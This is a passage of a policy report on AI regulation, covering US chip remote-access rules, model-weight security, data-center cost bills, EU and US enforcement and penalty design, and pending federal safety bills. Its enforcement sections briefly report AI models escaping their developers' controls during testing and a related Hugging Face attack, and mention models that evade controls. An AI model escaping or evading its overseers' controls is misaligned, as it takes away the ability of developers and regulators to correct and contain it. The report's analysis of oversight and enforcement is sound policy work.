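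On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places.

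A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats this figure from TechCrunch. In a year at 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

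The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of 50 unrelated operators, the 35,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 84 days at the same utilization, although coordinating so many sites would slow the run. It is unclear whether the customer's own software would make those sites "linked". Morrison Foerster calls the aggregation method a key issue for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

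Much of the enforcement falls to suppliers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot just avoid asking. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

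The rule also covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, and chips whose use changes after delivery. A data center that was already above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a license whoever the end customer is, but recipients headquartered in the United States can report monthly instead.

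The legal basis for restricting remote access is questionable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which it would not have needed if it already had that authority. It now says a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A data center that relied on the earlier advice has a good argument against punishment for past rentals. Congress could settle the question for the future, and the latest version of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

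The rule is also a poor substitute for a safety law, because it sorts customers by nationality. It lets a reckless developer in London rent 100,000 chips without a license. Policy has been inconsistent even toward China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved 75,000 chips for the Chinese company Alibaba by May 2026, a hundred times the number that now triggers the rental rule, although none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then.

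### Protecting the weights

Once training is over, the most dangerous part of Developer B's project is the model file. At 600 gigabytes, it would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief would need far fewer chips to run the model than B used to train it.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations required a license, which the government would refuse by default except for listed allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the aim as keeping weights held abroad under strict security. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed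 its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

The remaining provisions are mostly in laws about developers. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU requires security for systemic-risk models. A federal bill in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would have an advisory committee develop best practices for securing access to models and laboratories, which would be useful but not binding.

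A law could instead set a few specific requirements, such as limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one gigabit a second, someone could copy B's model in 80 minutes. At one megabyte a second, it would take a week, and the company would have a reasonable chance of noticing. That limit still allows more than 200,000 tokens a second, so it need not interfere with a chatbot. The cloud provider controls the building, the hardware and the network connection, while the developer controls its own passwords and employees, so a law that put the whole duty on one of them would leave no one clearly responsible for part of the system.

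### Making data centers answer for their costs

A utility normally recovers the cost of new power lines from its customers over decades. Suppose it spends $600 million on lines for a data center, to be repaid over 30 years, and the center closes after five. The remaining customers could owe $20 million a year for 25 years. For 500,000 households, that is $40 a year each, before financing costs.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
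|---|---|---|
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054) | Public reports on energy and water; limits on a tax break | Introduced July 2026 |
| No Harm Data Centers Act | Data centers pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure | Introduced April 2026 |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Faster or simpler permits, with protections for electricity customers | Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on 9 November 2026 |
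| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | No construction or upgrades until Congress passes a broad AI law | Introduced March 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers document a general-purpose model's energy use | Applies since August 2025 |

Warner's S. 5054 has the most detailed disclosure rules. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that they cover any data center that demands at least 25 megawatts of power, whether or not it runs AI. New centers would have to submit estimates of their electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. Existing centers would report every year, and the government would publish the figures. The bill would also void contract terms that keep the required information secret, so utilities could no longer use nondisclosure agreements to withhold it.

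A company could owe up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to, so a negligent delay of 60 days could cost $3 million. But it is unclear who would collect the fines. According to Warner's summary, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency could impose them, while King & Spalding found no federal enforcer named in the bill. States could choose to enforce the bill themselves.

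Under S. 5054, AI data centers without a high green-building rating would also lose *bonus depreciation*, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profits at once. For $1 billion of servers, an immediate deduction saves $210 million at the 21% federal tax rate. An ordinary first-year deduction of 20% would save $42 million, so the company would pay $168 million more tax that year and recover it over the next few years. Another bill in Warner's package would deny the same tax break to all AI data centers for five years and spend the money on retraining workers. If both bills passed unchanged, a green rating would bring no tax advantage during those years.

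The Senate's permitting bill is the furthest along. Crowell & Moring report that it would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers' power use and transmission. The commission regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, but states set most household rates, so the protections could not cover every cost on a bill. The Senate still had to consider amendments and vote on final passage. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a national AI law also has a title on protecting electricity customers.

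The EU's duty applies to the model instead of the building. A provider must record a general-purpose model's energy consumption, or estimate it from the computation used, and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. On the assumptions in the chip table, training Developer A's model took about 140 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 13,000 American homes use in a year. That figure can help officials study AI's energy demand, but a town can't use it to work out how much water a particular building will take.

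Local voters have gone further than Congress. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

### The Sanders moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), combines safety and cost rules more completely than any of these measures. It would immediately halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. The ban would cover sites above 20 megawatts that have high-power server racks or liquid cooling, and sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale".

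Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, and protect consumers' electricity bills, the climate and union jobs. Communities could also reject a data center, and the government could not subsidize one. One of the new laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium.

The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, but existing data centers could keep running, and one with 100,000 H100s could still train a new frontier model every month. The best argument for the bill is that it would give AI companies that want new data centers a strong reason to support a safety law. But those companies would also have to wait while Congress negotiated over subsidies and wages, which have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

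### One registry, two statutes

To enforce both safety and cost rules, regulators need to know who owns a data center, where it is and how much power it can draw. A shared registry would spare operators from reporting these facts twice and help officials detect false reports. For example, a site with a declared 5,000 H100s should draw about 7 megawatts. If the utility's meter showed 46 megawatts, officials could ask the operator to explain the difference. Malaysia may soon be able to make such comparisons, because its trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose both chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

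But electricity use is a poor guide to danger. A 46-megawatt building could use the same amount of electricity over 90 days whether it trained a frontier model or streamed films. Even a site below the threshold in S. 5054 could train such a model in under six months. If further training on pathogen data used 1% of Developer B's original computation, a 25-megawatt site could finish it in about two days with little effect on its annual electricity use. Power consumption is useful mainly for ruling out small sites, since a 1-megawatt site using H100s would need more than ten years to train a frontier model.

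A registry designed for cost rules may also omit what a safety regulator needs. The quarterly reports in S. 4214 would cover water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the number of chips or the names of customers. Disclosure also conflicts with security, because residents need public figures for water and electricity, but a published list of where companies keep their most valuable model weights would help thieves.

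It would be better to have one registry, with a public part and a confidential part, and separate statutes that use it. The energy and environmental agencies could run the cost rules, and Commerce or a safety office could see the records on chips and tenants. A dispute over tax breaks would then not delay cluster reporting, and a court decision against one statute need not affect the other.

### Privacy, cost and relocation

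Identity checks can intrude on many people who pose no danger. A provider has to check Americans too to find out which customers are foreign, and the 2024 proposal would have applied to a student renting one server. A law aimed at large training runs could start the checks at 1,000 advanced chips. Renting that many for 30 days costs about $1.3 million at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per chip per hour, and a customer who spends that much has probably already negotiated a contract under its own name. A developer would then have to split the 32,500-chip run among more than 30 providers to escape the checks. The law should also forbid using the checks as a reason to read customers' data.

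The cost objection is strongest for small cloud companies, which have few staff to trace who owns a customer. A threshold based on chips also helps them, since a small provider with 500 H100s could never reach it. Most of the data for energy and water reports come from meters that operators already need for billing. Operators would mainly lose secrecy under S. 5054, and a company's wish to hide its water use from the town that supplies it deserves little weight.

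Relocation is a harder problem. If one county bans data centers, a company can build in the next. That may satisfy residents who voted on noise and water, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when trained 50 miles away. Stricter checks on American clouds could similarly push customers to foreign ones. S. 4214 is meant to prevent this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, and the November rental rule applies to covered chips anywhere outside the United States. Both depend on continued foreign demand for chips subject to American law. Each new restriction gives foreign buyers another reason to fund alternatives, so Congress should save export controls for uses it seriously wants to stop.

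## Designing penalties and enforcement

Registries, audits and incident reports help a government discover that a company has broken the law, but a company may still break it if getting caught costs less than complying. To prevent this, a legislature has to decide who brings the case, what that office may inspect, what counts as one violation, how large the penalty is and whether the company gets time to correct its mistake. The method of counting violations can matter more than the size of the fine, which gets most of the attention.

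### Who enforces

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission itself investigates and fines developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office does this work and was adding 38 people when these powers began on 2 August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

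National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus gave two groups to the AI Office alone. These are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms or search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If Developer A sells an assistant built on its own model, it answers to the AI Office, while a retailer that builds a parcel-tracking chatbot on A's model answers to a national authority.

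In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 and must go to court to obtain any fine. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) implements the RAISE Act and is funded by fees it sets for developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The state's attorney general seeks the penalties and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that a new $55 million research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks.

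An attorney general's lawyers know how to litigate, but they also handle cases from price-fixing to landlord fraud, and few of them can judge whether a test of a model was sound. A specialist office can hire people with that expertise. The Commission's arrangement is the quickest in principle because the Commission can act without first getting a judge's agreement. But it also makes one body investigator, prosecutor and judge, so the companies care a great deal about the procedure.

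### What the enforcer may inspect

The Commission can escalate from requesting documents and information to evaluating the model itself, ordering corrective measures and, in serious cases, restricting the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers, disobeying an order or refusing access to the model.

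Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The European Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of what the Commission's testers do, so that the provider cannot study the questions and prepare its model for them. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Because the Commission chooses the experts, the regulation avoids the main weakness of the American audit rules, which let the developer pick its auditor.

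CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for changes to the draft of this regulation to strengthen the rights of defence and protect the security of the models. The security concern is reasonable, since each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to take a copy, and the Commission could run most tests on the provider's own servers.

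SB 53 gives California no comparable right to test a model. The attorney general can subpoena documents, as Rob Bonta did before suing OpenAI, but this yields only information that someone has already recorded.

All of these offices also depend on tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's three channels for them. Members of the public can file a signed complaint, but not about breaches of the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Employees and contractors can report those breaches anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint against its developer. If Developer A skipped a required evaluation, one of its engineers or a company building on its model could therefore report it, but a member of the public would have no formal channel.

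California protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but their remedies under SB 53 are limited to court orders and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). An engineer who loses two years' salary after making a report would have to recover it under some other law. This limit is shortsighted because employees are probably the state's best source of information about internal testing.

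### What counts as one violation

Suppose Developer A's framework promises outside tests of every new model. A releases three models without them and takes 30 days to put this right. At $1 million per violation, the maximum depends on the unit:

| Unit | Violations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The broken promise | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million |
| Each model on each day | 90 | $90 million |

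SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million "per violation" when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. It has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide how to count them. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a case involved three models, the state might argue that the second and third were later violations, bringing the total to $7 million.

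The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill pending in New York, would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. Daily fines suit a duty that a company keeps neglecting, such as publishing a report, because the company can stop the fine by complying. They are less suited to a single act, such as releasing a model's weights without testing it, because someone has to decide whether the violation ended with the release or is continuing.

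An older California law shows how much a penalty can depend on what counts as one violation. The state's general ban on unfair business practices allows only $2,500 per violation, but judges have counted many violations in a single case. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication separately, at $1,250 each. If a court counted the same way and applied the $2,500 maximum, a developer that misled 100,000 customers about safety could owe $250 million, far more than it would under SB 53 for one false public statement.

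### How large the penalty is

A fine can be a fixed sum or a share of revenue, and the EU combines the two. A provider of a general-purpose model can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit rises to 7% or €35 million for banned practices, such as government-run social scoring, and falls to 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities misleading information, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. For small companies, these last two limits are the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum.

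The rule for model providers has no such relief, so, somewhat perversely, the smaller company faces a much higher maximum fine relative to its revenue. Developer A's limit is 3% of $700 million, or $21 million. For Developer B, 3% would be only $2.4 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead, which is around a fifth of B's annual revenue. The Commission has to keep the fine proportionate and would probably not fine B that much.

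The American limits are fixed dollar amounts that don't vary with revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million in the amendments of March 2026. Developer A takes in $1 million about every twelve and a half hours, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every ten or eleven minutes.

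A fine that small may even do harm. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A public finding that an AI company broke a safety law carries a stigma that a day-care fine doesn't, but the company could still easily budget for a penalty of ten minutes' revenue.

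### Whether there is time to correct

Some laws give a company a *cure period*, a fixed time after a warning in which it can fix a violation without paying a penalty. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days. This makes sense for a missing web page or a late form. It works badly for testing before release, because a company could release an untested model, run the tests only after a warning, and keep everything it gained by releasing early.

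The EU has no automatic cure period for model providers, but it leaves them a lot of room to negotiate. The Commission can invite a provider to a "structured dialogue", accept its commitments and make them binding. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, but they may not share those secrets with the provider.

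The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Some steps, such as a request for documents, restart the five years, up to a total of ten. The long period helps the Commission fine companies that hide violations. In October the Commission proposed similar rules for the AI systems it supervises directly.

In urgent cases, the Commission may give a company no time before acting. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission already has this power, whereas a shutdown power in California is still only a recommendation.

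### Would the fines deter Developer A?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard calculation for penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company cares only about expected profit, it breaks a rule whenever its gain (G) is larger than the penalty (F) times the probability that the state catches it (p). To deter the company, the penalty must therefore be larger than G ÷ p.

Suppose Developer A can earn an extra $50 million by skipping some tests and releasing its model early, and the state has a 30% chance of finding out. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million.

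| Penalty | Most that Developer A could pay | Share of $167 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU, breach of a model provider's duties | $21 million | 13% |
| EU, banned practice | $49 million | 29% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.6% |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | 1.8% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 18% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 54% |

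None of these penalties would deter A. The table includes the EU's limit for banned practices only for scale, since an early release is not a banned practice. In every row except the last, the maximum is below $50 million, so A would profit even if the state caught it every time. Penalties under the RAISE Act 2.0 would reach $167 million if a first violation lasted 167 days or a later one lasted 56 days. California's would reach that amount only after 167 separate violations.

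The European limit has the same problem for companies of any size, even though it grows with revenue. A 30% chance of losing 3% of annual revenue is an expected loss of 0.9%, or about three days' sales, so the fine deters only violations that earn a company less than that. A's early release is worth 26 days' sales. Deterring A would take a fine of about 24% of its annual revenue, which few legislatures would vote for.

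A higher chance of detection deters as well as a larger fine. Illinois's annual audits could raise that chance, and its attorney general also receives incident reports directly. If an audit raised the chance of catching A from 30% to 90%, the necessary fine would fall to about $56 million. That is still more than any one-off fine in the table, but a legislature could plausibly adopt it.

Taking the model off the market can also cost more than any of these fines. Developer A has only one model, and if all its revenue depended on that model, a worldwide suspension would cost it about $1.9 million a day, with losses passing $167 million after 87 days. But the Commission can restrict the model only in the EU, and if A made a quarter of its sales there, it would take almost a year to lose the same amount. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective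 orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

Becker's formula leaves out several costs that may make A more careful than the table suggests. If publicity about the violation drove away customers who brought in a tenth of A's annual revenue, the necessary fine would fall by $70 million, to $97 million. Lawsuits by injured people or angry investors would lower it further. A company that wants government contracts may fear losing the government's goodwill more than paying a fine. However, A's managers may be less careful if they expect to leave before the state finishes its case. The 30% is also an assumption, because nobody has enough cases to estimate the real figure.

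Personal liability is also missing, and it can be a strong deterrent because a company's money can't shield an executive from every penalty. The RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law passed after Enron, is a precedent. Under it, an executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Even without the threat of prison, an officer who has to sign will probably ask the safety team for evidence first. But an officer can still truthfully certify that the company followed a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

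The calculation also assumes that the state should deter A's early release, which is right only if the release does more harm than good. If the release adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million, twice what A gains, and the state should deter it. If the skipped test was a formality, a $167 million fine would prevent a useful release. The Commission must consider the gravity of an infringement when it sets a fine, so it can distinguish these cases.

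### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first requests for information soon after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also gives safety and copyright as the main subjects.

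Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but a model provider cannot safely do so, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information.

In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been that summer, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings had not yet begun but were planned for that month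 or January, although some outlets were already calling the Commission's questions an investigation. The Commission has not fined either company.

Any such case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, since it exempts some research before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That is sensible policy but an awkward reading of the law, because the precautions that would have prevented the escape all belong to the testing phase, when the official says the rules don't apply. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development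 as well as use. But that duty applies most clearly to a model already on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased.

Opinions differ on how strictly the Commission should enforce the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that campaigns for strict enforcement, replied that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Several groups have since urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use all their powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing and test results.

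Political pressure discourages early fines. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. The Commission also has some reason to wait for a strong case, because a court could overturn an early fine based on weak legal grounds and make later fines harder to impose. It has less reason to delay testing the models itself, since it can do that without accusing anyone.

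California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and does not appear to have led to any fines. The best-known complaint came in February from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against model misbehavior that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections were needed only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

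No public ruling on the complaint is known. The complaint illustrates how hard SB 53 is to enforce, because the state would have to prove what OpenAI meant by its own promise, and the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. Private groups can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for the fine. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on the laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Those older laws cover many kinds of conduct, and he did not have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

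New York and Illinois have no record yet because their laws start on 1 January 2027.

### Fines, lawsuits and safe harbors

A legislature can also let injured people sue. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is still a good guide to when this works better than regulation. Lawsuits work better when the company knows more about the risk than the government does, because the company then chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. Damages grow with the harm, go to the victims, and don't depend on a legislature guessing the right sum in advance. Lawyers who hope for a share of the damages may investigate cases that an attorney general has no time for.

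Shavell also identified conditions under which liability fails, and advanced AI meets most of them. A company can't pay more than it has. In the example with a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, suppose Developer A could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected liability would be $20 million instead of $100 million, so it would still release the model early to gain $50 million. Victims may also be unable to prove that a particular model contributed to an attack, especially if the attacker used several. Lawsuits also begin only after the harm has occurred, even when that harm is a pandemic.

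The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the larger risk while it is still solvent. The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of case he has in mind. It would be difficult, though, for a jury to quantify a disaster that didn't happen.

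New European product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

Fines can be imposed before anyone is hurt, so they suit duties such as testing and reporting better than lawsuits do. Lawsuits work better for ordinary harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. A law should use both, because each is too weak alone. Even together, Developer A's expected European fine of $6.3 million and expected liability of $20 million equal only about half of what it gains.

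A *safe harbor* reduces or removes liability for a company that meets a stated standard. Supporters argue that companies invest more in safety when they know in advance what is enough, and that a small developer can't plan around the chance of a ruinous verdict. Both points are fair, but both depend on somebody knowing what the standard should be, and for dangerous capabilities nobody does yet. A complete safe harbor would remove a company's reason to exceed the standard, even if its own staff knew the standard was too low. California's legislators were right to remove the safe harbor from SB 813.

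When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider made under the EU's code of practice, so signing can lower a penalty without ruling one out. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and can ask for a lower fine on that basis, while Meta did not sign.

The case for a safe harbor is much stronger for reporting than for meeting a safety standard. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a NASA-run system, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine when a developer promptly reports a loss of control that hurt nobody, and keep the full penalty for a developer that hides one. The state would give up a little money but learn about far more near misses, including some that companies could otherwise probably have concealed.

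## What the federal bills would require

California and the EU can already fine a frontier developer, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to. The federal government cannot, because Congress has never passed a law on the safety of AI models. Members of Congress and one AI company have drafted proposals that range from requiring developers to let government testers see a model to banning the most powerful kind. The proposals differ mainly in what the government could do after a test finds something dangerous.

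### The voluntary baseline

For now, federal policy relies mostly on agreements that a company can leave. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to submit certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

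The best argument for the accord is its speed, since six leading companies signed it while Congress was still drafting bills. But nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that finds its promises too expensive can drop them and suffer only bad publicity.

In June, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No AI safety statute specified what officials had to prove or gave the company a right to a hearing. A federal law could therefore limit the government's power over AI companies as well as add to it.

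### The proposals in order

The table runs from the lightest proposal to the heaviest.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duties before release | Public body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Internal controls and an outside auditor, all voluntary | An overseer chosen by the president |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | Strong performance on dangerous tasks | Register the model and give testers access 21 days ahead | National Security Agency; National Institute of Standards and Technology |
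| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers of very large models | Test the model, publish a safety plan and a report | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Publish a report; larger developers also need a safety framework | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models | Safety framework and an outside check | Not named in the sponsors' announcement |
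| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced models | Design the model to prevent catastrophic risks | Under negotiation |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A list of dangerous abilities; 10^25 FLOP | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | A new federal agency |

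Only the FRONTIER Act has a full set of tiers, with duties that increase from one tier to the next. The Secure AI Act, Anthropic's draft, the Senate draft and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill each set a single threshold, and a model or developer that meets it takes on all the duties at once. The superintelligence bill has two levels, a ban and a pause. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet published a text that shows whether it uses tiers.

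### Access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would make the voluntary testing under Order 14409 mandatory. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks, everything needed to run a covered model, including the weights. It would also have to enter the model in a public registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

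The bill covers models based on their capability instead of the computation used to train them. According to King & Spalding, it applies to a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board would write and revise the tests. The bill could cover Developer A's small distilled model, which falls below every compute threshold. But "could be modified" is very broad, because a little fine-tuning can make many ordinary models more dangerous, and each developer would at first have to decide for itself whether its model is covered.

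The NSA could not stop a release. It would share guidance on any threat it found, but the developer would not have to follow that guidance. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days or the developer disputes the results.

A developer that withheld access would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. That is about 5% of Developer A's daily revenue, but less than a tenth of a percent for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The Attorney General would first have to notify the developer and allow seven days to comply, so a developer could perhaps release a model early, wait for the notice and then provide access without paying anything.

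The best argument for this bill is that the NSA knows more about serious cyberattacks than any private evaluator, and that officials who cannot block a release have little power to abuse. With three weeks' warning, they could help owners of vulnerable systems fix the flaws. Critics can reply that if the government learned of a grave danger, it could not stop the release. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and might prefer to keep some flaws secret.

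### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The independent evaluators that Anthropic proposed in June would have to register with Commerce. According to a Politico report of 16 October, relayed by CNA, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

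Only a federal judge in Washington could then stop the model, and only at Commerce's request. The draft would bar every other federal department or officer from suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, a description that would not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

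Supporters of the judge-only rule can cite what happened to Anthropic in June. A judge has no chip contracts to protect and no quarrel with the company, and would see evidence before the model stopped. The rule also suits the company that wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

### The FRONTIER Act

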